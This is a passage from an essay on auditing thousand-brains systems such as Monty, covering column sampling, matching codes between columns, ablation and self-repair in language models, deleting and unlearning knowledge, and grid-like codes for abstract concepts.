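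Critics are less convinced. In the news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford calls it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work inside. Hilton's point could hold even if the units are readable, because an auditor could label every unit and still not know how thousands of them work together to produce an answer. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that people want to look inside models partly to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail there.

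There is some practical evidence, though. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that ordinary units helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. However, the units were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

These findings weaken the argument that a system needs sparse codes to be readable. If most units in a dense network have one main function, sparse codes can't make the network much easier to read, and random names would make it harder. Sparsity may still matter, because the units that Tigges and colleagues studied have most of their effect when strongly active, which is a natural form of sparse activity. The case for sparse connections is stronger, since Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that single weights in dense models remain very hard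 to describe.

### Numenta's networks and noise

Numenta also built sparse networks, but to test how well they cope with noise. In *How Can We Be So Dense?*, Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019) trained networks in which each unit receives input from a random part of the layer below and only the *k* most active units in a layer stay on. Those units keep their different activation strengths, unlike SDR bits, which are either on or off.

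On noise-free images of handwritten digits, the best dense network was correct 99.3% of the time and the best sparse one 99.1%. Ahmad and Scheinkman then tested 11 noise levels, making from 0 to 50% of the pixels nearly white. Averaged over all levels, the sparse network was correct 94% of the time and the dense one 88%. On noisy recordings of spoken digits, the sparse network gave about 29% more correct answers than the best dense one.

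They also varied the two kinds of sparsity separately in the last hidden layer of the digit network, while the earlier layers kept their sparse activity. The table gives the average accuracy over all noise levels, calculated from their totals.

| | Sparse connections | Dense connections |
|---|---|---|
| **Sparse activity** | 94% | 91% |
| **Dense activity** | 64% | 93% |

Sparse connections helped slightly when activity was sparse but did great harm when it was not. Evidence about one kind of sparsity can therefore mislead us about another, even within a single network.

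Ahmad and Scheinkman did not examine what the units meant, and one part of their design might make the units harder to read. To use the layer's full capacity, the network favours units that have been active less often than a target rate. In the digit network the target was 14.3%, but each digit appears in only about 10% of the images. A unit that responded to every seven and nothing else would fall short of the target, so the rule would push it to respond to something else as well. This might be a similar stroke in another digit, which an auditor could understand, but the rule does not require any similarity. This is an inference from the rule, and checking it would require examining a trained network's units.

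### What would carry over to a column

The results on noise are the most likely to apply to SDRs because they depend on the same mathematics of overlap, but they don't help an auditor work out what an unknown code means.

The findings about readable units could apply to cells that learn what to respond to, such as those that come to represent object features, but not to the random object names in the 2017 simulations. Cammarata's explanation depends on training that groups related things together, which random assignment doesn't do. Even with perfect tools, an auditor who studied a cell belonging to eight random names would find no shared V shape.

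The results for sparse connections may apply to a column that has learned only a few objects. But a column adds connections with every object it learns, whereas OpenAI's training method fixes the number of connections, so anything new a model learns has to fit within that limit. As a column learns more objects, its circuits would probably become less like those in OpenAI's models.

The softmax experiment suggests checking weak activity for hidden concepts. A strictly binary SDR has no weak activity, because each cell is either on or off, but information can still be spread across the cells that are on. OpenAI's results on sparse activity are also a poor guide to SDRs, because one unit in four was active in most of its models, while only about one bit in 50 is on in a typical SDR. A more direct test would train two columns on the same objects, one with random names and one with learned codes,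 and compare how well short descriptions predict when each cell fires.

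## If many columns model the same thing, is it enough to read a few?

An auditor who could read one column perfectly would still have to decide how many to read. Jeff Hawkins estimates in a podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 281*) that the human neocortex has about 150,000 columns. At an hour per column, a person working full time would need about 75 years to read them all.

The estimate assumes that each column covers about one square millimetre of cortex. If columns are 300–600 micrometres wide, as in the 2025 paper, the same area would hold roughly half a million to two million of them. For an auditor who reads only a sample, the total matters less than the share of columns that have the relevant model.

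### One design, different contents

The argument for reading only a few columns starts with their similarity. In *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*, markellingsen asked whether the project would model the prefrontal cortex separately. The team replied that columns are strikingly similar throughout the neocortex, with about 100,000 neurons in each. Monty's modules also share one design and one message format, so a tool that can read one module can read them all, and any flaw an auditor finds in the learning algorithm is present in every module.

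The similarity between columns has limits. Hawkins says in the interview that the first visual region of primates has machinery that other mammals lack, and he expects engineers to adjust Monty's modules for some sensors. Kvalsund and Lepperød note that anatomists still debate how similar columns are.

More importantly for sampling, the review also distinguishes between artificial networks that copy a module along with everything it has learned and those that copy only its design. In the first kind, all the modules share one set of parameters, so an auditor could read them all by reading one copy. In the second, each module learns its own parameters. Monty is the second kind, because each of its modules builds its own object models. An auditor who reads one module can learn how all of them store a mug, but would have to check the others to find out which have stored one.

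Even modules with identical parameters can do different jobs at once, because they receive different inputs. In some of the robots that Kvalsund and Lepperød review, a module may change its role when the robot loses part of a limb. To find out what a module is doing, an auditor would have to look at its current activity as well as its parameters.

### How many columns to read

Suppose a share *f* of all columns has a model of the mug, and the auditor reads *s* columns drawn at random. Each reading misses the model with probability 1 − f, so the chance that all of them miss it is

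P(miss) = (1 − f)ˢ

The table applies this to 150,000 columns. The last row uses the exact probability for drawing columns without repeats.

| Columns with the model | Share of all columns | Chance that 300 readings miss it | Readings needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 10% | Almost zero | About 30 |
| 1,500 | 1% | 5% | About 300 |
| 150 | 0.1% | 74% | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.0007% | 99.8% | 142,500 |

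If the brain has as many models of each object as Hawkins and colleagues estimate, an auditor should find a model of a familiar object, such as a mug, by reading a few thousand columns, a small fraction of the total. But knowledge stored in only a few columns is practically impossible to find.

If an auditor reads 300 columns and finds no model of a mug, they can be fairly confident only that less than 1% of columns have one. There could still be more than a thousand such models.

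These figures also assume that the tool makes no mistakes. If it recognises only half of the mug models it reads, 300 readings will miss a model with a 1% share 22% of the time instead of 5%. If instead it recognises every mug model but falsely reports one in 1% of the other columns, 300 readings will produce about three correct reports and three false ones, and the auditor will have to examine all six.

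Nobody appears to have tried such sampling on a thousand-brains system. Clay wrote in the forum thread that the project was not yet modelling and analysing large numbers of modules in a hierarchy. Monty's published experiments use only a handful of modules, so an auditor can read every one.

### When models cluster

The formula holds only if the auditor draws each column independently from the whole cortex, which is difficult with a tool that reads a patch of neighbouring columns at once. Suppose a model is in every column of one area that covers 1% of the cortex, and nowhere else. Three hundred independent readings would miss it 5% of the time. Ten patches of 30 neighbouring columns also make 300 readings, but they would miss it about 90% of the time because they provide only about ten chances to land in that area.

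The theory gives good reasons to expect clusters. What a column can learn depends on its sense and region, so only some columns can learn the smallest printed letters. Columns also differ in experience. For example, a person's fingers may have explored the underside of a mug that their eyes have never seen.

When models cluster, even random readings can be wasteful. Suppose one region has 1,500 columns, a tenth of them model a certain small letter, and no columns elsewhere in the cortex do. Then 300 random readings across the cortex would miss the letter 74% of the time, while 30 random readings inside the region would miss it only 4% of the time.

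An auditor can therefore divide the columns into groups, for example by sense and region, and sample each group separately, which statisticians call *stratified sampling*. This saves the most work when the auditor can skip some groups. An auditor searching for printed letters, for instance, can skip most columns for touch. An auditor who doesn't know where to look would need 30 readings from each of 100 such regions, or 3,000 in total. Taking the same number of readings at random across the cortex would work almost as well, missing the letter 5% of the time.

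Grouping readings by region still makes an auditor less likely to miss something in a small region. If the region had only 150 columns, 15 of them with the letter, 3,000 readings spread over the cortex would miss the letter 74% of the time, while 30 readings inside the region would miss it about 3% of the time.

The groups should depend on the columns' input, which may differ from what their position suggests. Jim Rutt, the host of the podcast, points out that in blind people, parts of the cortex that normally process vision often process hearing or touch instead. In Monty, an auditor can look up which sensor feeds each module. Differences in experience are harder to allow for, because the auditor would need a record of what each sensor has explored.

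### Matching private codes

Suppose the sample includes a column for a fingertip and a column for a patch of the retina, and both have learned mugs. If they work like the columns that Hawkins and colleagues simulated in 2017, the auditor can't yet compare their models, because each column has its own random codes for objects.

The auditor could match the codes by letting both columns explore the same objects and counting how often their codes are active together. The table shows an invented example with 40 trials, ten each with a red mug, a blue mug of the same shape, a jar and a key.

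| | Retina code 1 | Retina code 2 | Retina code 3 | No settled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finger code 1** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Finger code 2** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Finger code 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Finger code 2 and retina code 3 represent the same object. If the auditor knows that one of them represents the jar, they can give the other the same name. Finger code 3 has no matching retina code, which suggests that the retina's column never learned the key.

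Finger code 1 matches two retina codes because a finger can't feel colour. A program that allowed only one partner for each code would match it with the code for one mug and report that the finger's column doesn't represent the other. The copies are partial, so an auditor should expect some codes to have several partners and others to have none.

The auditor also has to compare whole codes instead of single cells. Suppose each column has learned the same 400 objects, and each object's code uses 40 of 4,096 cells. Each cell is then part of the codes for about four unrelated objects. If all the objects appear equally often and one at a time, a finger cell and a retina cell that share only the mug have a correlation of about 0.24, where 1 means they always fire together. Even a cell's best match in the other column would typically share only two of its four objects, by coincidence, for a correlation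 of about 0.5. An auditor who compared single cells could easily conclude that the columns have little in common, although both have learned the same objects.

The auditor could use the links that columns learn for voting as a first guess, but controlled trials are more reliable because the auditor can present a cup without its saucer.

Matching the codes only shows that two models are of the same object. To check whether they agree about it, the auditor could compare distances, which don't depend on where each column's coordinates start. If a mug's handle is 4 centimetres from the rim in one model and 7 in the other, at least one model is wrong. If one model has no handle, its sensor may never have reached that side. A disagreement therefore indicates an error only where both sensors have explored the same part of the object. This procedure is inferred from the theory, and nobody seems to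 have published an attempt at it.

### Do separate learners find the same features?

Matching is only useful if separate learners divide the world in similar ways. Language models offer some evidence on whether they do, because researchers can train the same network several times from different random starting values, called *seeds*.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, all with the same design and training data. The researchers ran them on the same 100 million tokens of text and calculated the correlation between every pair of units from different versions. They called a unit *universal* if its best correlations in the other versions exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5 on average.

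Only 1–5% of units counted as universal, depending on the model. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 did. The universal units usually had a clear meaning. For example, some responded when the previous token contained a comma, and others responded to medical text.

The share depends heavily on the threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison for the small GPT-2 with 5 million tokens and found that 5.7% of units were universal at the usual threshold, 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. Switching off all the universal units changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others changed them very little. The recurring units therefore seem to be the most important, although much of this effect came from the first layer.

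A unit can also be readable without a counterpart in another network. Two networks might both represent medical text, one with a single unit and the other with a pattern across several. Sparse autoencoders might reveal such matches because they extract features, which can span several units. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its autoencoder training gave robust results with two seeds.

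Larger comparisons were less encouraging. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. They then paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one to maximize average similarity. In 42% of the pairs, the two features were closely similar. For a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

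Across nine autoencoders trained with different random seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. These features were not all noise, since one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

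Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 using 96 seeds. About 52% of the features in an autoencoder reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With an older type of autoencoder, 76–81% of features reappeared in nearly every run, but it reproduced the layer's activity less accurately. Longer training reduced the share of features that hardly ever reappeared, which levelled off at about 8%.

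The unstable features differed individually from run to run, but together they covered nearly the same *subspace*, a limited set of directions in the network's activity. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same field with grids set at different angles, and their maps would cover the same ground even though none of the grid lines matched.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features they found in the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. An auditor who compared features one by one would therefore underestimate how much two learners have in common.

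Larger structures may also recur more reliably than details. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes four models trained from different seeds. Their overall organisation was very similar, although one part of it developed differently in some of them.

These experiments are all favourable cases, because the learners received the same data. Columns receive input from different patches of skin or retina, so their features should match less well. Monty's current modules avoid most of this difficulty because programmers chose the kinds of features the modules store.

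### What agreement can prove

An auditor who has matched several copies can keep what they have in common. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly pooled features from several runs, selected the ones that recurred most and built new autoencoders from them. After brief further training, the new autoencoders reproduced the network's activity about as well as ordinary ones, and their features were more stable. An auditor who treated columns this way would reliably identify what many columns had learned, but would discard anything that only one had learned.

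Checking for agreement can also expose mistakes in the reading tool. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic explanations of the features could still score well, so an auditor relying on them might have believed the network contained meaningful concepts. But the share of features that recurred across seeds fell sharply.

This check works only if the copies don't share the cause of the mistake. Paulo and Belrose describe a study that matched autoencoder features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They later learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the autoencoders in the collection it used had started from the same seed, and they suspect that the good matches depended on this.

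Shared experience can cause false agreement too. If a teacher gives Monty the wrong label for a mug, every module that learns from that label will store the same mistake. Suppose such a shared cause makes all columns wrong about 2% of details, and that each column is otherwise wrong 10% of the time, independently of the rest. The chance that *k* columns are all wrong about a detail is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1ᵏ

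This is about 12% for one column, 3% for two and 2.1% for three. Reading more columns cannot bring it below 2%. On these assumptions, an auditor would do better to read two or three copies of each model and spend the remaining time on other objects.

Voting makes independent agreement harder to find. If columns influence one another as Hawkins and colleagues describe, and do so while still learning, voting could change the models they store. For example, if its neighbours' votes lead a module to recognise a jug as a mug, it might add the jug's spout to its stored model of the mug. An auditor could later find the same spout in several models and mistake it for independent confirmation. This is an inference from how Monty extends a model after recognising an object.

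The auditor could reduce the risk by comparing columns that learned from different mugs, on different occasions and without voting. But if all those mugs had the same unusual handle, the columns' models will still all include it as a feature of mugs. To find an error like that, someone has to test the models on mugs that none of the columns have sensed.

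## Can knowledge that is stored many times be found, tested and removed?

An auditor who has found several matching models of a mug still doesn't know which of them the system relies on. The usual way to find out is *ablation*, which means switching off one part and running the system again to see what changes. If the behaviour gets worse, the part mattered, but a part may still matter when nothing changes, because other parts may hold the same knowledge.

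### Five modules that know the mug

The Thousand Brains Project's *Multiple Learning Modules* describes a version of Monty with five learning modules. Each has its own sensor and sends its votes to the other four. Suppose that all five have learned the mug, that Monty reports an object once two modules have recognised it, and that a module without a model of the mug finds no match.

| Modules that still have the mug | Monty's answer | Effect of deleting one more model |
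|---|---|---|
| 5 | Mug | None |
| 4 | Mug | None |
| 3 | Mug | None |
| 2 | Mug | Monty stops recognising the mug |
| 1 | No answer | None |

An auditor who deletes the model from one of the five modules, tests Monty and restores the model before moving on to the next will see no effect in any of the five tests. Each copy therefore looks unnecessary, although Monty couldn't recognise the mug at all if all five were deleted. Deleting two or three models at a time also changes nothing, so 25 of the 31 possible combinations of deletions look harmless. A system with a thousand modules would have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three to test.

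A sixth module that had never learned the mug would give the same result as the other five, so the test can't distinguish a module with a spare copy from one with no copy.

Measuring something finer than the final answer, such as the number of steps Monty takes to reach it, helps only a little. Monty might need a few more steps with four modules than with five. But each module averages the votes it receives, so if four others send similar votes about the mug and one of them stops voting, the average stays nearly the same.

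### When a language model loses a part

Language models compensate for missing parts even though nobody designed them to keep copies. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it had produced for other prompts. They focused mainly on attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text.

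Later layers compensated most when a layer in the middle of the network was removed, restoring about 70% of the loss. If that layer had added 10 points to the score of the right answer, removing it would lower the score by about 3 points. Without compensation, the score would fall by at least 10 points, and by more if later layers depended on the removed layer. Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from layers near the end that normally lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less.

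McGrath and colleagues found this behaviour in a model trained without *dropout*, a method that switches off parts of a network at random during training and so rewards spare capacity. An earlier group had suspected that dropout causes the behaviour.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested what happens when a model loses a single *attention head*, one of the units that work side by side within an attention layer. The tests covered several model families on general text. For many heads in later layers, the model partly compensated for the loss. The amount varied too widely from one token to the next, even for the same head, to fit a rule such as "70% of the lost effect is restored". Sometimes the model predicted better without the head.

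Some of the compensation was a side effect of rescaling. A model rescales its total activity before producing its output, so removing one contribution enlarges all the others. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this explains up to 30% of the compensation.

They don't think compensation makes ablation useless for finding important parts. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so even a weakened effect usually stands out. This is reasonable for language models, but it doesn't help with the five modules, which matter equally and can completely replace each other.

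### Removing the main parts first

One solution is to look for backups only after disabling the parts they might replace. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using GPT-2 small and a well-studied task. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it has to continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the name.

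The intact model scored the right name 2.57 points higher than the wrong one. Disabling all three heads reduced this gap by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. When Gong and colleagues disabled the backups too, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

They score each remaining head *u* by how much its effect grows once the main set *S* is gone:

score(u) = effect of removing u after S − effect of removing u from the intact model

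In the mug example, suppose *S* consists of three of the five modules. Removing either of the other two then changes the answer, so both get a high score. The sixth module scores zero. Gong and colleagues also prove that in some networks, no measurement of single parts in the intact model can distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

The method ranks a randomly chosen known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The number of tests the first method needs grows with the number of candidates rather than the number of pairs, which would matter in a system with thousands of modules.

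However, the auditor has to start from the right main set. When Gong and colleagues started from other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. An auditor of the five modules would have the same difficulty, because the remaining copies show no effect until three are removed.

Other recent work suggests that such redundancy is common. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing a group of closely connected heads together did far more damage than the total from removing each head separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a search for the circuit behind a behaviour can return structurally different circuits that do the same job. An auditor who has found one circuit for a fact therefore can't assume it is the only one.

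### Backups and brakes

A part that seems to compensate for a removed one may not contain a copy of its knowledge. Suppose one unit adds 10 points to an answer and a later unit responds by subtracting 6, which leaves 4. If an auditor removes the first unit, the second has nothing to respond to and stops subtracting, so the answer loses 4 points instead of 10. A backup copy that supplied 6 points would have the same effect on the answer.

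There was early evidence for such brakes in GPT-2 small. In the task with Mary and John, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to two heads that normally work against the leading answer. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation is of this kind. Instead of only switching a unit off, they varied its signal gradually. They found that the contribution *E* of a later unit follows a straight line,

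E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. The term "own" is what the later unit contributes without the signal. If γ is negative, the unit is a brake, or *counterweight*. A backup that switched on only in an emergency would give a bent line instead.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units in four language models that judged statements true or false. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the signal, with 52 acting as counterweights and 16 strengthening it. Lines fitted to the results at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. The proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere, because the team chose units that promote or suppress words for true and false.

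They also tested the task with Mary and John. Seven of the ten heads they could reach fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. This conflicts with the description of the backups as dormant, but both accounts imply that removing one part makes it look less important than it is.

The difference between a backup and a counterweight matters when an auditor wants to remove knowledge. Deleting a counterweight from the intact model makes the answer stronger, so an auditor who deleted every part that seemed to compensate could reinforce the fact they wanted to erase. The auditor can check a suspected backup by first removing it alone. If the answer gets stronger, the part is a counterweight.

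Monty's modules are real copies in the sense that each one can recognise the mug by itself. The size of the compensation in language models is therefore weak evidence about Monty.

### Deleting the mug from Monty

According to the Thousand Brains Project's *Object Models*, each module has a long-term memory that stores, updates and retrieves its object models. The documentation doesn't describe a way to delete a model, but a module's saved models form a dictionary with one entry per object, so a programmer should be able to remove the mug from a module by deleting one entry. The other modules have their own memories and would still recognise the mug.

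The auditor would have to repeat the operation in every module that has a model of the mug. This is easy in a small system if the models have labels. If the modules assigned their own names to the models, the auditor would have to draw each model to see which ones were mugs.

The timing of a deletion also matters, because each module has a *buffer*, a short-term memory for the current episode, and adds its contents to long-term memory when the episode ends. If an auditor deletes the mug model while the module is exploring a mug, the module may store it again when the episode ends. It would be safer to delete the model between episodes or to clear the buffer as well. This is an inference from the documented order of events.

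A module that keeps learning can also rebuild the model the next time it senses a mug. Without labels, it either extends a similar model or starts a new one, as a project member confirms in the forum thread *How could Monty speak?*, so the mug could come back in two ways:

- The module finds no match and stores the mug under a name such as "new_object_2". A search for "mug" would miss it.
- The module mistakes the mug for a cup and adds the handle to its model of the cup. The deleted knowledge is then back, and the model of the cup is wrong.

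Either could happen after a single encounter, because Monty stores each point in one step. The auditor could prevent it by switching learning off, but Monty would then stop learning about everything else too. The module can't be set to exclude only mugs from learning either, because it would need some model of a mug to recognise one.

Removing only part of a model can also fail because some modules rebuild their models from stored statistics. These modules use *constrained* models, which divide space into a grid of small boxes. For each box, the module stores the number of observations and their average location and features, and it builds the object model from the boxes with the most observations. When it senses the object again, it updates these statistics and rebuilds the model. If an auditor removed the handle's points from the model but left the statistics alone, the handle would probably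 reappear at the next update, even if the sensor never touched the handle again.

Constrained models also make it harder to say which modules contain knowledge of the mug. Two modules can receive the same input, yet one stores the whole mug coarsely while the other has room only for small objects in fine detail. The second might have a model of the handle if it had encountered a handle separately. An auditor would have to decide whether removing the mug models includes removing this handle model.

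Finally, there may be copies outside the system. *Possibility of sharing Monty Learnings* describes how someone could train a module once, reuse it in many systems and give it to other people. A deletion in one system would not affect those copies. Copying could also make corrections easier, though this is an inference from the document. The owner could repair one module and send it to everyone who uses it, but replacing a whole module would erase whatever the copy had learned since it was made, so it would be better to send only the corrected model.

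### Facts that return in language models

Deleting a fact from a language model is harder because the model has no dictionary of facts. Researchers have tried to find where a model stores a fact and then change the weights there. In *causal tracing*, they disturb the model's processing of a name such as "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer outputs the right city. They then restore the original activity in one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the right answer, that layer seems to hold the fact.

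In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that tracing results barely helped predict which layer was best to edit. They could often change a fact by editing a layer where tracing had not located it. One possible reason is that an edit can add something elsewhere that overrides the stored fact without erasing it.

An overridden fact may still be recoverable. Patil, Hase and Bansal tested this in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, also from 2023. They used an editing method to delete facts from the open model GPT-J, then tried to extract them by rephrasing the question and by reading the activity of intermediate layers. Their attacks recovered the deleted information 38% of the time.

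Deeb and Roger used further training instead in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They took models that had apparently unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the tested facts. Retraining could not have taught them those facts, so the unlearning must have hidden most of the knowledge without removing it.

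An auditor could run the same test on Monty by deleting the mug and the jar, teaching it the jar again and then showing it the mug. Since a module stores each object's points separately, relearning the jar should not bring back the mug's model. If Monty recognised the mug, the auditor would know that a copy had survived. Nobody appears to have reported this test, but it would be a better check than only showing Monty the mug straight after the deletion.

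### What a deletion leaves intact

Separate models make it easier for an auditor to remove one object and keep the rest. Monty forgot little in Leadholm and colleagues' continual-learning experiments, which they attribute to its sparse, local updates. Those experiments only added objects, but the same separation should protect the remaining objects when one is deleted.

If a module has 77 models and the auditor deletes one, the auditor can directly check whether the other 76 are still identical to their saved versions, as they should be. In a language model, an edit changes weights that many facts may share, so the auditor can only test a sample of other facts and hope the rest are unharmed.

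In some cases, deleting one object's model also affects another object. If a module has merged a mug and a cup into one model, deleting it removes both. If a higher module stores a car with references to a tyre in a lower module, deleting the tyre leaves the car's model with a reference to something that no longer exists.

Removing a model can change behaviour even when the remaining models are intact. A module without a mug model may identify a mug as the closest remaining match, such as a cup, instead of reporting an unknown object, especially if the sensor rarely reaches the handle. A robot that used to pick up mugs by the handle might then grasp them around the side, which could be a problem if they contain hot coffee.

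The Thousand Brains Project's *Learning Module* lets each type of module store its models in its own way, so a later version might be harder to edit. In the simulated neural column of 2017, objects have random sparse names that share almost no cells. This would partly protect other objects when the mug is removed, because switching off all the mug's cells in layer 3 would hardly affect any other object's name.

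But the mug's shape would remain in the connections between layers 4 and 6a. The column would lose the name and keep most of the knowledge, much like the edited language models. The protection also depends on the names being random. With the project's similarity codes, a fork and a knife could share most of their bits, so switching off the fork's bits would also damage the knife's code.

### The cost of spare copies

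Redundancy makes a system hard to correct for the same reason that it makes the system hard to break. Suppose that damage destroys each copy of a model with a probability of 10%, and that an auditor trying to remove the model finds and deletes each copy with a probability of 95%, in both cases independently of the other copies. With *k* copies, damage destroys them all with a probability of 0.1ᵏ, and the auditor removes them all with a probability of 0.95ᵏ.

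| Copies | Chance that damage destroys all of them | Chance that the auditor removes all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 86% |
| 10 | One in 10 billion | 60% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

With ten copies, the model survives almost any random damage, and the auditor still has a reasonable chance of removing them all. Further copies add little protection but soon make complete removal nearly impossible. To have a 95% chance of removing all of 1,000 copies, the auditor could miss, on average, only about one copy in 20,000. The auditor can show that a model is common by reading a sample of the columns, but has to find every copy to delete it.

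A single column's sparse codes create a similar trade-off, because their tolerance for noise would also help the mug's name survive an incomplete deletion.

Removing every copy of a model isn't always necessary. If Monty needs two modules to report an object, one surviving copy won't produce an answer. Leaving that copy may be acceptable if the aim is to stop Monty from acting on a wrong model of a mug. But if the model is secret, every copy has to be removed, because anyone with access to the last module could draw the model.

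The trade-off is also much weaker when copies are easy to find. In Monty, a program can search every dictionary, so the chance of missing a labelled model should be close to zero however many modules there are. Neural columns have no such dictionaries to search, so the auditor would face the full trade-off.

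## Would abstract concepts, plans and goals be readable too?

A model of a mug is convenient for an auditor to read because each part of the mug has a place in ordinary space. According to the Thousand Brains Theory, columns use the same machinery for mathematics, language and social life as they do for physical objects. If so, an auditor would also have to read models of things that have no shape, as well as the system's goals.

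### Reference frames for ideas

Leadholm and colleagues claim that reference frames represent all objects, from those held in a hand to concepts of society and mathematics. On this view, thinking is a kind of movement that "only happens in mental space", as Viviane Clay is quoted saying in the forum thread *Monty and Graphs*. Clay and colleagues suggest that a module could learn the structure of the space itself, which might have fewer dimensions for a melody and be more abstract for a family tree.

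To keep its place in a family tree, a module would need a rule for combining steps other than simple addition. Path integration only adds up movements. This works for a finger, because moving it 3 centimetres right and then 2 centimetres up leads to the same place as moving up first and then right. But the order of steps matters in a family tree, where a man's wife's father and his father's wife are different people.

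The best-known evidence for abstract reference frames in the brain is an experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues (2016). *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* (Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves, 2020) describes it. Participants saw drawings of a bird whose neck and legs could change length. Each bird corresponds to a point on a plane whose axes are neck length and leg length, so a bird that changes shape moves across the plane. The participants first learned to associate certain birds with Christmas symbols. Then, in a brain scanner, they watched a bird change for one second, imagined the same change continuing for another four, and chose the symbol they would have reached.

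A scanner can't detect single grid cells, so the researchers looked for an effect of the cells' triangular lattice. The lattice has three axes, 60 degrees apart. If many cells share the same lattice orientation, their combined activity should be stronger for movements along an axis, such as at 0, 60 or 120 degrees, than for movements halfway between. Constantinescu and colleagues found this sixfold pattern as people "moved" through the space of birds. It appeared in much the same regions as when people navigate a physical space, and was consistent between scans more than a week apart.

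The experiment supports the idea that the brain can treat a set of concepts as a map. But the researchers chose two visible properties that vary continuously, and few abstract ideas are so orderly. The signal also combines the activity of so many cells that it can't show whether each column has its own reference frame.

Later results are mixed. Kaya and colleagues looked for the same pattern in responses to vowels, which also form a roughly two-dimensional space, defined mainly by how open the mouth is and where the tongue sits. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 22 Italian speakers and found no dominant sixfold pattern. The brain seemed to encode vowels by their phonetic features instead. This suggests that the brain doesn't use a grid for every two-dimensional space, but it doesn't refute the bird study, because the sounds lasted only a quarter of a second and the recording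 method was different.

*A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* reports a sixfold signal in parietal and frontal regions during another abstract task. *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* reports a sixfold signal for emotions in part of the prefrontal cortex, but not in the entorhinal cortex, where grid cells for physical space are best established. The effect was statistically reliable but small, with an average correlation between activity patterns of 0.080 for directions that matched the grid and 0.073 for those that didn't. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* describes its evidence of grid-like activity as incomplete.

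*A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models* offers a rival explanation, in which grid-like activity may be a by-product of learning categories. Its computer model sorts experiences into clusters, which spread out evenly in a hexagonal pattern when the model explores an empty box. When the model learns about animals, it forms one cluster for birds and another for mammals. If this explanation is right, an auditor would often find no regular lattice behind a concept and should look for clusters instead.

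### Storing a fact about a person

Monty's published experiments use only physical objects, so it has not demonstrated any of this. In the *Monty and Graphs* thread, Rich Morin asked what three-dimensional space has to do with a statement such as "Hojae is a researcher at the Thousand Brains Project". A developer agreed that the statement doesn't fit into physical space, but thought that Monty could "eventually" learn a space of relationships. A module might store such facts as a graph. To work out how many dogs the project's researchers own, it would follow the links from the project to its researchers, then from each researcher to their dogs, and count the dogs.

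This would be a different kind of graph from the ones Monty stores now. Monty's model of a mug is a cloud of points, and the software relies on their positions and makes little use of links between them. In a graph of relationships, the information is in the links, and the positions may mean nothing. The developer did not yet know what kind of space Monty would need. The space might define only which points are close together, or also distances and angles, and it might be flat or curved. The answer matters for Monty's current algorithm, which recognises objects by rotating them and measuring distances.

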